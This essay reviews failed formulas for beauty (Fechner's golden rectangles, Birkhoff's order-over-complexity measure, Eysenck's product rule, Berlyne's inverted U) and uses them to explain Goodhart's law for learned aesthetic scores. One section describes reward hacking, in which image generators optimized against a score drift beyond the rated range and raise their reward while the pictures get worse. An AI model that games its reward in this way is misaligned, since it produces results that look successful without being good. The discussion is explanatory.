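# What failed formal measures of beauty teach about optimizing learned aesthetic scores

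## What it means to measure beauty, and four ways to test a measure

An aesthetic measure is a formula, written down in advance, that computes an object's beauty from properties such as its proportions or symmetry. Modern attempts began in 1933, when the mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed dividing an object's order by its complexity. Others later tried entropy, compression and fractal dimension. Some of these quantities predict what people like among pictures of one kind, or what one particular person likes, but none has held up as a general law.

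Newer scores are learned from human judgments instead of calculated with a set formula. A learned aesthetic predictor learns from human ratings to score an image's visual appeal. A preference model learns from people's choices between images, usually ones made from the same written prompt, to predict which image they will prefer. Developers now train image generators to produce pictures that get higher scores from these models.

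Formulas and learned scores are both proxies, meaning measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing they care about. Whether the old formulas' failures are a fair guide to how the new scores will do depends on what failed, since "the formula did not work" can mean several different things.

### Unity in variety, and the golden rectangle

An old account of beauty, called unity in variety, holds that a beautiful thing has enough in it to hold the eye and enough organization that the parts still belong together. By this standard, neither a blank wall, which lacks variety, nor a rubbish heap, which lacks unity, is beautiful. Vico-Prieto, Cagigas and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental approach to the study of beauty*, trace the idea of balancing variety and simplicity to the ancient Greeks, and they describe an early experiment that seemed to show it. In 1894 Edgar Pierce set two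 upright lines 60 cm apart and asked six people to place a third between them where it looked most agreeable. Everyone put it off-centre. But when fixed lines already stood at 0, 20 and 60 cm, people tended to put the next one at 40, which evens out the spacing. Pierce took this as a need for balance. Presumably an even arrangement of three lines is too plain, while a fuller display can use some regularity.

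Researchers now call the two ingredients order and complexity. Order is the structure and organization in a stimulus, such as symmetry, repetition and alignment. Complexity is the quantity and variety of information in it. The old idea is weak as a theory because it does not specify how much variety should go with how much unity, so hardly any finding could count against it.

In his *Vorschule der Aesthetik* (1876), Gustav Fechner, one of the founders of experimental psychology, argued for an aesthetics "from below", which collects individual responses and infers general laws of beauty from them. He contrasted this with the philosophers' aesthetics "from above", which posits the laws first and deduces how people ought to respond.

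He tested Adolf Zeising's claim about the golden ratio. A line is divided in this ratio when the whole is to the longer part as the longer part is to the shorter, which makes the longer part about 1.618 times the shorter. Zeising built a system of proportion on the ratio in 1854, and *The golden ratio* quotes him calling it "the universal law" behind all striving for beauty in nature and art.

Fechner laid ten white rectangles of equal area on a black table. Their proportions ran from 1:1 to 5:2, and the seventh, 34:21, was very nearly golden. People without artistic training picked their favorite, and many also picked their least favorite. Of the 347 responses that Vico-Prieto and colleagues report, 35% went to the golden rectangle, 20.6% to the slightly squarer 3:2 and 20% to the slightly longer 23:13. Nobody picked the golden rectangle as their least favorite. Most votes for least favorite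 went to the longest rectangle (40.9%) and the square (31.9%).

That is a broad peak, since three neighbouring shapes share three-quarters of the choices. Fechner concluded only that a range of rectangles, including the golden one, pleased people most. *The rise of golden numberism* (2026) notes that he found "the aesthetic value of Zeising's golden ratio to be overestimated". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics* recounts his further doubts. Blue-collar workers liked the square just as well, and people might have been responding to a resemblance to envelopes and books, in which case the experiment measured familiarity with those objects.

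Later work has not confirmed the peak at the golden ratio. In *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research*, Redies, Bartho and colleagues (2025) conclude that carefully controlled modern studies do not support any general superiority of the golden ratio. In the broadest recent check, *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) had people in ten countries rate randomly drawn rectangles for pleasantness from 1 to 7. Ratings were highest for the square and fell gradually as the rectangles became wider or taller. No country showed a peak at the golden ratio, although South Korea had peaks near 4:3 and 3:2, the proportions of familiar screens and frames.

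The square ranked close to last in Fechner's experiment but first in Lee and colleagues' study. The two studies differ in century, participants and procedure (one choice among ten cards shown together, against a separate on-screen rating for each shape), and neither establishes which difference matters. Fechner's practice of measuring beauty has outlasted his finding about the rectangle. Phillips, Norman and Beers (2010), in *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited*, credit him with introducing the idea of evaluating beauty by a metric.

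### Ratings, averages and correlation

In a typical modern study, researchers ask many people to rate the same images, average the ratings of each image, and compare the averages with some score. Averaging is useful because differences in people's moods and private associations mostly cancel out, but it can also make people's tastes look more alike than they are.

*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings of a standard set of images called OASIS. When the researchers split the raters at random into two halves, the average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of individual people correlated with one another at only about 0.40. These figures are consistent. If any two viewers' ratings correlate at *c*, a standard formula gives the correlation between the averages of two groups of *n* viewers as *nc* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*). With *c* = 0.40 and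 groups of 60, this is 24/24.6, or 0.976. On the same simple assumptions, a model that predicted the average perfectly would correlate with a single viewer's ratings at about 0.63, the square root of 0.40.

An average can even land on something nobody prefers. If half of a group prefers a 5:4 rectangle and the other half a 2:1 rectangle, the mean preferred ratio is 1.625, almost exactly the golden ratio. *The golden ratio as an ecological affordance leading to aesthetic attractiveness* suggests this kind of averaging as one possible reason why studies of golden rectangles disagree.

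Correlation, usually written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line trend) to 1 (every point on one rising line). Its square is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, which is 36% at *r* = 0.6 but only 1% at *r* = 0.1. A correlation depends on which objects and people were included. It also weights every object equally, so what happens to a few extreme ones may barely affect it.

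Ratings can test a formula for beauty, but a learned score is built from them. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* (Brachmann and Redies, 2017) describes both kinds of measure. Birkhoff arrived at his ratio by argument, so ratings come in afterwards, as a test. The computer scientist Ritendra Datta and colleagues started with 3,581 photographs from the website Photo.net and split them into those with high and low ratings from the site's users. They computed 56 properties of each photograph (colourfulness, saturation, aspect ratio and so on) and let an algorithm find which combinations separated the two groups. Because the score is built from ratings, a fair test needs images that weren't used in training. Later models learned their own properties from the pixels instead of using hand-picked ones. They predicted ratings better, but nobody could read off which properties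 the score depended on.

### Fit, scope, agreement, maximum

Four questions are worth asking of any measure of beauty, written or learned.

The test of fit is whether the score matches people's ratings of the objects studied. A reported correlation or accuracy usually measures this.

The test of scope is whether the match holds for other kinds of object. The golden ratio does badly here too, but not uniformly. *The golden ratio as an ecological affordance leading to aesthetic attractiveness* reports that viewers slightly preferred golden proportions in photographs of people but not in geometric figures, the reverse of what Fechner's table would suggest. *Time to let go?* reports a test using real art images with the foreground object at the golden ratio, in the centre or at a 3/4 ratio. Neither people's stated judgments nor a test of their automatic associations showed a clear preference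 for the golden placement.

To test a score for agreement, we check whose ratings it matches. In 1903 Angier had nine people divide a line at the most pleasing place, 72 times each, and only two of them chose the golden section with any regularity. For rectangles, *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) cites later work that found large differences between people which stayed stable within each person. So the average preference was weak because people had definite but different tastes, not because they were indifferent. Learned scores are harder to test for agreement because, as Brachmann and Redies point out, the raters on photo websites are often anonymous, and nobody knows their age, sex or cultural background.

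The test of maximum is to find what scores highest on a measure and check whether people find it beautiful. To pass, the top scorer must beat more than a weak rival. Vico-Prieto and colleagues showed students pairs of black-and-white designs adapted from Mondrian paintings. The students preferred the version divided at the golden ratio to one with its main division at a sixth of the width, but not to one divided in half. An experimenter who had tried only the first comparison would have counted it as a success for the golden ratio.

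The highest-scoring rectangle is easy to check, because rectangles of fixed area vary in only one number and an experimenter can lay out the whole plausible range on a table. An image has millions of pixel values, so any set of rated images covers a tiny part of what is possible. The highest-scoring image may well be unlike any that people have rated.

### The best of a thousand

If a score rises and falls with beauty, the object with the highest score may be close to the most beautiful one. A little arithmetic shows how far a good result on fit supports this conclusion.

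Suppose 1,000 candidate images each have a score and a true value, both standardized to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two correlate at *r*, both follow bell curves, and expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected true value of the top-scoring image is *r* times 3.24.

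At *r* = 0.6 this gives 1.94. The image is very good, though not as good as its score suggests, and a random pick would have an expected value of 0. At *r* = 0.1 the expected value is 0.32, and the winner is better than the average candidate only about 63 times in 100, so the score is a weak guide but better than none. As long as the straight line holds, selecting by score helps, and searching more candidates helps further. With a million candidates, the top score averages about 4.86, and the expected true value at *r* = 0.6 rises to 2.92.

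Suppose next that the line bends at a score of 2. Up to that point, expected true value is still 0.6 times the score, but beyond it each further unit of score lowers expected true value by one unit. The highest-scoring of 1,000 images now has an expected true value of 1.2 − 1.24, or −0.04, which is about average, while an image scoring exactly 2 has an expected value of 1.2. With a million candidates, the winner's expected value drops to −1.66, well below that of a random pick.

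Only about 23 of the 1,000 candidates score above 2, so the reversal lowers the correlation across all candidates only from 0.60 to 0.57. Nobody would notice that difference in an ordinary rating study, and if the study included no images scoring above 2, the reversal would not appear in the data at all.

This general point is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed of monetary policy in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Strathern's generalization, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of the mechanisms that either version covers. In two of them, the causal and the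 adversarial, somebody's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. The other two need only selection, and they correspond to the straight line and the bent one.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high proxy selects for both, so the winner's high score is partly due to luck. This explains the gap between 3.24 and 1.94. The effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but fairly benign. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount the score.

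Even the benign case requires very large errors to be rare enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. If huge errors are common enough, the highest scores go mostly to objects whose scores are far too high. Pushing the score further is then either useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful, which they call the strong form.

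In extremal Goodhart, selection picks candidates outside the region where the relation was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can go wrong. The measure may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the observed range, as when a straight line approximates a curve that bends only slightly there. Or the relation may actually change past some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that works in a breeze but reads too low in a hurricane, when the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. Discounting the score by *r* does not help, because *r* was estimated in the observed region and may not hold outside it.

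*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that not every proxy fails when it is optimized, and concludes that a proxy needs to be checked under the selection it will guide. For a measure of beauty, that means producing the objects that score highest and showing them to people. The check matters more for a generator than for a search through existing pictures. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 photographs can at worst turn up an odd photograph, but a generator trained to raise the score can make images unlike any that people rated. Its reward can then climb while the pictures get no better or get worse, which is known as reward hacking.

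## Birkhoff's formula: order divided by complexity

Birkhoff, a Harvard mathematician known mainly for his work on dynamical systems, published *Aesthetic Measure* in 1933, after thinking about the idea for almost 30 years. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, traces the idea to his listening to music, where he noticed how much depended on the pattern of the notes. He wanted one formula for polygons, ornaments, vases, melodies and poems.

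Birkhoff divided an aesthetic experience into three stages. The viewer first makes an effort of attention, which grows with the object's complexity, C. A feeling of value, the aesthetic measure M, then rewards this effort. Finally, the viewer realizes that the object has some harmony, symmetry or order, O, which may be partly hidden. Birkhoff took the reward to be the amount of order per unit of effort, so M = O/C.

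The formula turns unity in variety into a testable claim. If one object is twice as complex as another, it needs exactly twice the order to be equally beautiful. The formula also implies two familiar pieces of advice to artists, recounted in Futility Closet's *Graceful Figures* (2011), which are to cut complexity where that doesn't reduce order and to add order where that doesn't increase complexity. Birkhoff allowed that M might be some function of O/C instead of the ratio itself, but he never specified one. Any function that increases with O/C would give the same ranking of objects.

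The hard part is deciding what to count. Garabedian (1934), in *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure*, an early review of the book, quotes Birkhoff's statement of the problem as defining O and C "within each class of aesthetic objects" so that their ratio gives the right measure. Polygons, vases and poems therefore each have their own rules. Because the rules differ, Birkhoff's scores of 0.80 for a Ming jar and 0.83 for the opening of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" don't show that the poem is more beautiful than the jar.

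Most of the formula's content is in the definitions of order and complexity, which Birkhoff chose himself. He had little evidence that he had chosen well, because in effect he fitted the measure by hand to one rater, himself. According to Hübner and Ufken's *On the beauty of vases*, he calculated M for several examples of each kind of object and reported that the results agreed well with his own sense of the objects' beauty.

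### Scoring a polygon

Birkhoff's definition of order depends on a distinction between formal and connotative associations. Formal associations come from basic properties of the object. Symmetry, repetition and balance add to O, while unclear form, tiresome repetition and needless imperfection subtract from it. Connotative associations are all the others, including what an object means, brings to mind and is good for. Birkhoff had "no intention of denying the transcendent importance" of the connotative side in art, but he left it out of the formula.

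Polygons suited him because they have so few connotations. He considered figures of similar size, disregarded color and material, and set aside the viewer's education and culture. Garabedian counts 90 polygons that he scored in this way. The formula was

M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C

and Douchová sets out the rules for each term:

- C, the complexity, is the number of straight lines on which all the edges lie. Edges that line up share a line, so a six-pointed star has twelve edges but a complexity of only 6.
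- V, for vertical symmetry, is 1 if the left half mirrors the right and 0 if it doesn't.
- E, for equilibrium, is 1, 0 or −1, depending on how well balanced the figure looks. The rule uses the position of the figure's center relative to its left and right extremes. Any figure with V = 1 automatically has E = 1.
- R, for rotation, depends on the number of times, q, that the figure coincides with itself during a full turn. If the figure also has vertical symmetry, R is q/2 up to q = 6, and 3 for anything higher. Some figures without vertical symmetry qualify for the same values if their overall outline has it. Other figures with rotational symmetry get 1 if q is even and 0 if it is odd.
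- HV, for the horizontal-vertical grid, is 2 if every edge is horizontal or vertical, as in a rectangle or a letter H. It is 1 if the edges follow a slanted grid, as in a diamond, or fit a grid only in part. Otherwise it is 0.
- F, for unsatisfactory form, collects the faults. These include angles under 20°, corners or edges that are too close together, and edges that run in too many directions. One fault makes F = 1, and two or more make it 2.

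An upright square lies on four lines, so C = 4. It is symmetrical and balanced (V = E = 1), coincides with itself four times in a full turn (R = 2), fits the grid (HV = 2) and has no faults, so its measure is 6/4, or 1.5. An equilateral triangle resting on its base also has V = E = 1, but R is 1.5 and its slanted sides fit no grid (HV = 0), so its measure is 3.5/3, or 7/6. A regular six-pointed star standing on one point has V = E = 1, R = 3 and HV = 1, so its measure is 6/6, or 1.

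Some of these rules are easier to defend than others. Symmetry about a vertical axis counts twice, once in V and again in E, while symmetry about a horizontal axis and parallel edges add nothing. Tipping the square onto one corner lowers its measure from 1.5 to 1.25, because it now fits a slanted grid. Birkhoff was open about his cut-offs being conventions. To define how close is too close, he chose a tenth of the figure's greatest width, which he said was "for definiteness".

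### Why the square wins

No polygon scores higher than the upright square. The proof starts by bounding O. V and E are at most 1, R is at most 3 and HV is at most 2, so O cannot exceed 7.

The upright square has the highest M of any polygon, at 1.5. A polygon needs at least three lines. Those on exactly three are triangles, and the best of these is the equilateral triangle, at 7/6. A polygon on five or more lines has an M of at most 7/5, or 1.4, even if every term in O is at its maximum. A polygon on four lines can coincide with itself at most four times in a full turn, which limits R to 2 and O to 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. Its M is therefore at most 6/4, which only the upright square reaches.

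Birkhoff wrote that it follows from his formula "as a 'theorem'" that the square is the best of all possible polygonal forms, but added that such reasoning "becomes a mere game if carried too far". He seems to have trusted the formula to sort ordinary polygons but not to identify the most beautiful one.

The square is a plausible winner, since Lee and colleagues' raters also liked it best among rectangles. But they liked rectangles gradually less as the shapes grew longer, whereas Birkhoff's rules give every other upright rectangle the same 1.25, whether it is shaped like a playing card or a ruler, until it is so thin that F applies.

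The proof also shows that the square scores highest mainly because O can't exceed 7, while C has no upper limit. A polygon on 20 lines can't score above 0.35 however well organized it is, so the highest score has to go to a very simple polygon.

### The tests of 1936 to 1941

Psychologists soon compared the formula with other people's responses. R. C. Davis published a test in 1936, J. G. Beebe-Center and C. C. Pratt in 1937, D. J. Wilson in 1939 and Hans Eysenck in 1941. According to Douchová, the psychologists usually asked volunteers which objects they preferred, then looked for a correlation between those preferences and M. The objects varied from study to study and included polygons.

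The results were mostly negative. Douchová concludes that none of the studies confirmed the measure, and Hübner and Ufken write that they found "little support" for it. In *Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation*, Nadal, Munar and colleagues (2010) say that Eysenck found "considerably low correlations" between Birkhoff's predictions and people's ratings of beauty. *Aesthetic Responses to Exact Fractals Driven by Physical Complexity* (Bies, Blanc-Goldhammer and colleagues, 2016) lists later studies by Munsinger and Kessen, by Boselie and Leeuwenberg, and by Martindale and colleagues in which the ratio failed to predict how people responded.

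A low correlation doesn't show whether the problem is O or C. Two more recent studies of polygons help to separate them. *Geometric Regularity, Symmetry and the Perceived Beauty of Simple Shapes* (2018) covered triangles and quadrilaterals and concluded that regularity is "usually but not always preferred". The sides of an ordinary triangle lie on three lines and those of an ordinary quadrilateral on four, so C hardly varies in such a set. The study therefore mostly tests something like O, which does fairly well, although symmetry did not perfectly predict which shapes people ranked highest.

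The denominator, complexity, fits the evidence less well than the numerator. *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (2015) reports that people judged polygons with longer outlines to be more attractive. When a second experiment held outline length constant, people preferred polygons with more concavities, the places where the outline turns inward. Each concavity adds edges, which usually lie on new lines, so C rises and M falls even though people like the shape more. Partial symmetry also made shapes more attractive, which again supports the numerator.

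So order seems to make a polygon more beautiful, as Birkhoff thought, but complexity can too. A formula that divides by complexity when complexity adds to beauty could easily have a correlation near zero with people's judgments, even though both order and complexity matter.

### Order times complexity

Eysenck had come to much the same view in the 1940s. According to Nadal and colleagues, he studied responses to a wide range of geometrical figures and found that features related to order and complexity both contributed positively to beauty ratings, contrary to Birkhoff's proposal. Bies and colleagues give Eysenck's replacement formula as M = O × C instead of M = O/C. The French information theorist Abraham Moles later adopted a product as well, with his own definitions of order and complexity.

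Eysenck also reversed Birkhoff's approach by starting from people's ratings and looking for the combination of features that would reproduce them. In that respect his formula was a forerunner of today's learned scores, although it had only a few terms and anyone could read them.

The numbers below come from multiplying Birkhoff's own O and C. They illustrate the form of Eysenck's rule but are not his predictions, because he fitted his own weights to his own data.

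| Figure | O | C | O/C | O × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Upright rectangle | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Equilateral triangle | 3.5 | 3 | 1.17 | 10.5 |
| Six-pointed star | 6 | 6 | 1 | 36 |
| Regular polygon with 100 sides | 3 | 100 | 0.03 | 300 |

The star overtakes the square, which many people might accept. The last row, a regular polygon with 100 sides, is harder to accept. It has V = E = 1 and R = 3. It fits no grid, and it has two faults because its sides are very short and run in many directions, so O = 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 − 2 = 3. Adding more sides can't lower O, because F can't exceed 2. The product is therefore at least three times the number of sides, and it grows without limit.

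A polygon with 200 sides has a product of 600, twice the score of the one with 100. On an ordinary page both would look like circles and hardly anyone could tell them apart, so one can't be twice as beautiful as the other.

The philosopher Francis Hutcheson ran into a similar problem in the 18th century. He ranked regular polygons by uniformity and variety, and he measured variety by the number of sides, so more sides meant more beauty until the eye could no longer cope. But three extra sides don't make a nine-sided figure more beautiful than a hexagon, and according to *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons*, nobody today believes they do.

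Both versions of the formula therefore have trouble at the maximum. O is capped and C is not, so how the formula treats C determines which shape scores highest. Dividing by C favors the fewest lines that still allow a good deal of order, which gives the square, while multiplying by C favors adding sides without limit. If people like some complexity but not too much, neither rule can be right over the whole range. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne later proposed a curve that peaks in the middle.

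None of this counts against Eysenck's findings about the figures he used. Presumably nobody in his studies rated polygons with 100 sides, and a rule can describe triangles, stars and crosses well but be useless for near-circles. This is a very small case of the bent line from the previous section, and we can find the bend by hand because there are only two quantities to follow.

### Twenty-five vases

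Hübner and Ufken's 2023 experiment is the clearest modern test of Birkhoff's rules for vases. Birkhoff applied his vase rules to eight Chinese vases and considered these rules less secure than his rules for polygons.

Birkhoff measured a vase's complexity by counting characteristic points along its outline: the ends, the places where the outline runs vertically (such as the widest and narrowest parts), the places where it switches between curving inward and outward, and any corners. He measured its order by counting how many of the distances between these points were in a ratio of exactly 1:1 or 1:2. Comparing widths with widths can add up to 4 to the order, heights with heights up to 4, and widths with heights up to 2.

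One of the vases in the experiment has five points on each side, so C = 10. Its base, middle and top are equally wide, which gives two independent 1:1 ratios. The four vertical gaps between points are equal, which gives three more. So O = 5 and M = 0.5.

Hübner and Ufken drew 25 simple vases by combining five S-shaped outlines, from slightly to strongly curved, with five widths. Sixty people, most of them university students, rated each vase on a sliding scale from "I do not like it" to "I like it very much", which the computer recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The average ratings ran from 15 to 71, but M took only two values across all 25 vases, and most of the vases shared one of them.

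The correlation between M and the average ratings was 0.20, which is not statistically significant. With so few vases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55, so the experiment doesn't prove that M is worthless. But it does show how coarse M is. A neck exactly half as wide as the belly scores a point, while one at 0.45 of the belly's width scores nothing, the same as one at 0.1.

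Tomáš Staudek had noticed this in 1999, when he morphed a wide vase into a narrow one through 15 versions. M took only five values, and twelve of the vases had one of just two values. He added a tolerance margin, so that a ratio close to the ideal gets partial credit, which shrinks as the ratio moves away. With a 10% margin, his version correlated with Hübner and Ufken's ratings at 0.48, more than double the correlation with a sharp cut-off, and accounted for 23% of the variation.

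Hübner and Ufken then dropped the ideal ratios and fitted a statistical model that used only the curvature and width of each vase. The model allowed each effect to rise and then fall, and to depend on the other. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings. The comparison with M is a little unfair, because they fitted the model to the same 25 averages they tested it on, while Birkhoff fixed his rules 90 years earlier. With eight predictors, the model would account for about a third of the variation in 25 random numbers by chance. But 96% is far more than that, so the shapes of these vases clearly carried information about how much people would like them, and M missed most of it.

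Disagreement among the viewers cannot explain the failure either. Each person's ratings correlated at 0.64, on average, with the mean of everyone else's, so there was a shared preference to predict, at least among these mostly young students.

The experiment was in some ways unfavorable to Birkhoff's measure. Every vase had the same width at its base, middle and top, so part of O never changed. Hübner and Ufken also varied curvature, which Birkhoff had discussed at length but left out of M because he found it too difficult to express precisely. But the experiment did directly test one implication of his requirements for vases, that the narrowest part should ideally be half as wide as the widest. There was an optimal proportion, as he supposed, but it depended on the width of the vase and ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, always below his 0.5.

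### What Birkhoff left out on purpose

Birkhoff's defenders can reply that he never claimed to predict everything people like. He excluded meaning and use from the start, so ratings influenced by either don't test his theory.

This defence has some force for vases. Birkhoff thought that a good vase should be stable, roomy and easy to handle, and from this he derived a rule that its narrowest part should measure at least an eighth of its height, but he didn't build the rule into M. In the 2023 experiment, the four vases that broke it received the lowest ratings. The lowest-rated vase had a neck so thin that Hübner and Ufken thought it looked fragile and unable to hold more than one flower. Birkhoff was right that use matters to the beauty of a vase, and a formula that leaves it out will be wrong about some of the worst vases.

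The defence is much weaker for polygons. Birkhoff chose them, and stripped them of color and material, to leave little except form. If the ratio also fails for polygons, meaning and use can hardly explain the failure.

According to Douchová, Harold McWhinnie offered a different defence in his 1968 review of the research, objecting that the psychologists had measured people's preferences and not their aesthetic judgments. Someone can judge a building to be beautifully proportioned and still prefer the shabby house they grew up in. Douchová agrees that the negative results need careful re-evaluation for this reason. The objection also applies to the vase experiment, because its scale measured liking and Hübner and Ufken treated the answers as ratings of beauty.

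But the gap between liking and judging is probably small for a plain black outline on a white screen, because people have no childhood memories of it to influence their answers. The correlations were also low in Eysenck's data, which Nadal and colleagues describe as ratings of beauty. Birkhoff defined M as a feeling of value that rewards the viewer's attention. That sounds closer to enjoyment than to a detached judgment of form, so asking people what they enjoyed seems reasonable.

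Some critics of the early tests complained that volunteers without an education in art have different preferences from artists and experts, but using trained judges would not obviously produce better results for the formula. Douchová reports experiments in which artists tended to prefer less predictable images and took less interest in highly regular ones, the opposite of what we would expect from a ratio with complexity in the denominator. She suggests that a mathematician may find symmetry more rewarding than other people do. If so, Birkhoff's judgment was an especially poor check on his formula, since he was likely to enjoy the properties he had decided to count.

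The most modest defence of M is Douchová's suggestion that a person's final judgment may depend on M together with other things, such as the viewer's background and the circumstances. Staudek's 23% for the vases is compatible with this. The polygon results are harder to explain this way, because the problem there is how the ratio treats complexity. Adding the viewer's background to the formula wouldn't explain why people preferred the shapes with more concavities.

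## Berlyne's inverted U and how far viewers agree

If complexity adds to beauty only up to a point, liking should rise and then fall as pictures get more complex, forming an inverted U. Daniel Berlyne's theory, set out most fully in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), predicts this curve, and the prediction became one of the best-known claims in the experimental study of beauty.

### Why liking should peak in the middle

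Berlyne held that a picture's arousal potential, its power to raise a viewer's general alertness and excitement, determines how much pleasure it gives. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016) lists three sources of arousal potential in his account. Psychophysical properties are physical ones such as brightness. Ecological properties signal something that matters for survival, such as food or danger. Collative properties, which Berlyne thought the most powerful, include novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict.

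Berlyne attributed the peak to two opposing brain systems. A reward system responds to fairly weak stimulation, so pleasure grows as a dull picture becomes more interesting. An aversion system responds only to stronger stimulation, but the displeasure it produces then grows until it outweighs the pleasure. According to Machado (2015), Berlyne expected this interaction to make people prefer intermediate complexity. Wilhelm Wundt had proposed a similar curve for stimulus intensity in 1874. Warmth, for instance, is pleasant, but heat hurts.

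An inverted U predicts that people like moderately complex shapes best, so it avoids giving the top score to the shape with the fewest lines or to one with endless sides, as Birkhoff's and Eysenck's formulas do. But the theory doesn't specify where the peak is, which Forsythe, Street and Helmy (2016) count as a serious weakness in *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings*. If liking rises with complexity across all of an experimenter's pictures, a defender of the theory can reply that none of them was complex enough to pass the peak, and if liking falls, that perhaps all of them had passed it. No choice of range can explain an upright U, in which people like the moderately complex pictures least.

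### Curves of every shape

Van Geert and Wagemans (2018), in *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, review studies of how liking changes as complexity increases. These studies found an inverted U for drawings of house façades and for random shapes, a steady rise for snowflakes and texture patterns, and an upright U for solid objects. Other studies have found that liking falls as complexity increases.

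The upright U came from an experiment by Phillips and colleagues. They made 50 virtual objects, in five sets of ten, by repeatedly rippling the surface of a sphere from different directions. They rippled the simplest object in each set twice, which left a smooth lump, and the most complex 31 times, which left bumps and hollows all over. They gave the objects a surface like red granite and printed each set on a sheet of paper. Each of 200 people saw one set and chose the object with the most attractive shape. The two most complex objects got the most votes, and the simplest came next.

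Phillips and colleagues considered the usual defence, that their objects were not complex enough to reach the peak. They replied that people could see the whole range at once, and that very few natural objects are more complex than the most complex one they used. The defence also explains only half of the result, because the simplest object should have been the least popular even if the peak lay beyond the most complex one.

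Berlyne's claim that complexity raises arousal has held up better than his claim about how arousal affects liking, which remains doubtful. Marin and colleagues point out that even studies that fail to find the inverted U usually find that people report more arousal as complexity increases. They found the same in their own experiment, in which 206 women rated photographs of everyday scenes, cartoon versions of those photographs, and paintings.

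Their experiment also showed that the relation between complexity and ratings can depend on what viewers are asked to rate. Each woman gave only one kind of rating, for beauty, pleasantness or liking. For the photographs and cartoons, none of the three ratings was related to complexity. For the paintings, after the researchers adjusted for familiarity, more complex works got somewhat higher ratings for beauty (a correlation of 0.26) and slightly lower ratings for pleasantness (−0.16), while liking was unrelated to complexity. A crowded battle scene, for example, might be beautiful without being pleasant. Neither correlation is large, but two studies of the same paintings could report opposite effects because one asked about beauty and the other about pleasantness.

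### Several things called complexity

The curves may also conflict because researchers have used the word "complexity" for several properties. Nadal and colleagues assembled 120 pictures that varied in complexity, in abstraction and in whether they were art. They distinguished three things that make a picture look complex: the number and variety of its elements, how disorganized their arrangement is, and asymmetry.

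Different kinds of complexity seemed to relate to beauty in different ways. Beauty ratings rose steadily with the number and variety of elements, followed a mostly descending U as the arrangement became more disorganized, and showed signs of an inverted U for asymmetry. Van Geert and Wagemans call this evidence preliminary, but it would account for much of the conflict between studies. An experimenter who makes a shelf more complex by adding different kinds of object is testing something different from one who does so by disarranging the objects.

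Berlyne's definition mixed order with complexity, because he counted disorganization as a kind of complexity. Van Geert and Wagemans prefer to treat disorganization and asymmetry as a lack of order. This fits the polygon studies, where order and complexity both seemed to add to beauty. It also means that a single axis from simple to complex can hide two changes with opposite effects. If patterns along that axis first gain variety and later lose organization, liking may rise and then fall even if there is no ideal amount of either.

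People don't have a general taste for complexity either. Van Geert and Wagemans cite a 1968 study by Rump, who found that someone's preference for one kind of complexity did not predict their preference for another.

### Thirty people and 144 patterns

Even when everyone rates the same patterns on the same scale, an average curve can mislead. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) tested this with a computer program that filled a square with copies of one shape in random grays. The program added steadily smaller copies, without overlap, until they covered 55% of the square or numbered 5,000. Four shapes (circle, hexagon, square and triangle) and 36 size settings gave 144 patterns.

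Thirty young adults saw each pattern for one second and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 9. In a second pass, they rated how complex each pattern looked. The researchers standardized each person's ratings so that someone who used only the middle of the scale counted as much as someone who used all of it. They then averaged the ratings for the four patterns that shared a setting, which left 36 levels of complexity.

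Average liking across all 30 people followed an inverted U as either perceived or objective complexity increased. The researchers measured objective complexity by the size of the compressed image file. Many researchers would have stopped there and counted this as support for Berlyne.

Güçlütürk and colleagues then sorted the participants by their liking ratings alone, using an algorithm called k-means. It starts with a guess at each group's typical ratings, assigns each person to the group whose typical ratings are closest to their own, recalculates the typical ratings, and repeats until nobody changes groups. The researchers tried two to eight groups, and two gave the cleanest separation.

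As perceived complexity rose, liking fell in one group of 20 people (*r* = −0.79) but increased in the other group of 10 (*r* = 0.87). Both groups rated complexity similarly, so they seem to have seen the patterns in much the same way but liked different ones.

The evidence for exactly two types of people is weaker. K-means always divides people into as many groups as the researcher requests, and comparing two groups with three or more can't rule out a continuous spread of tastes with no natural break. Güçlütürk and colleagues also found that a model with a separate straight line for each group fitted the ratings better than one curve for everybody. But they had used the same ratings to form the groups, which gave the two-group model an advantage, and they call their analysis exploratory.

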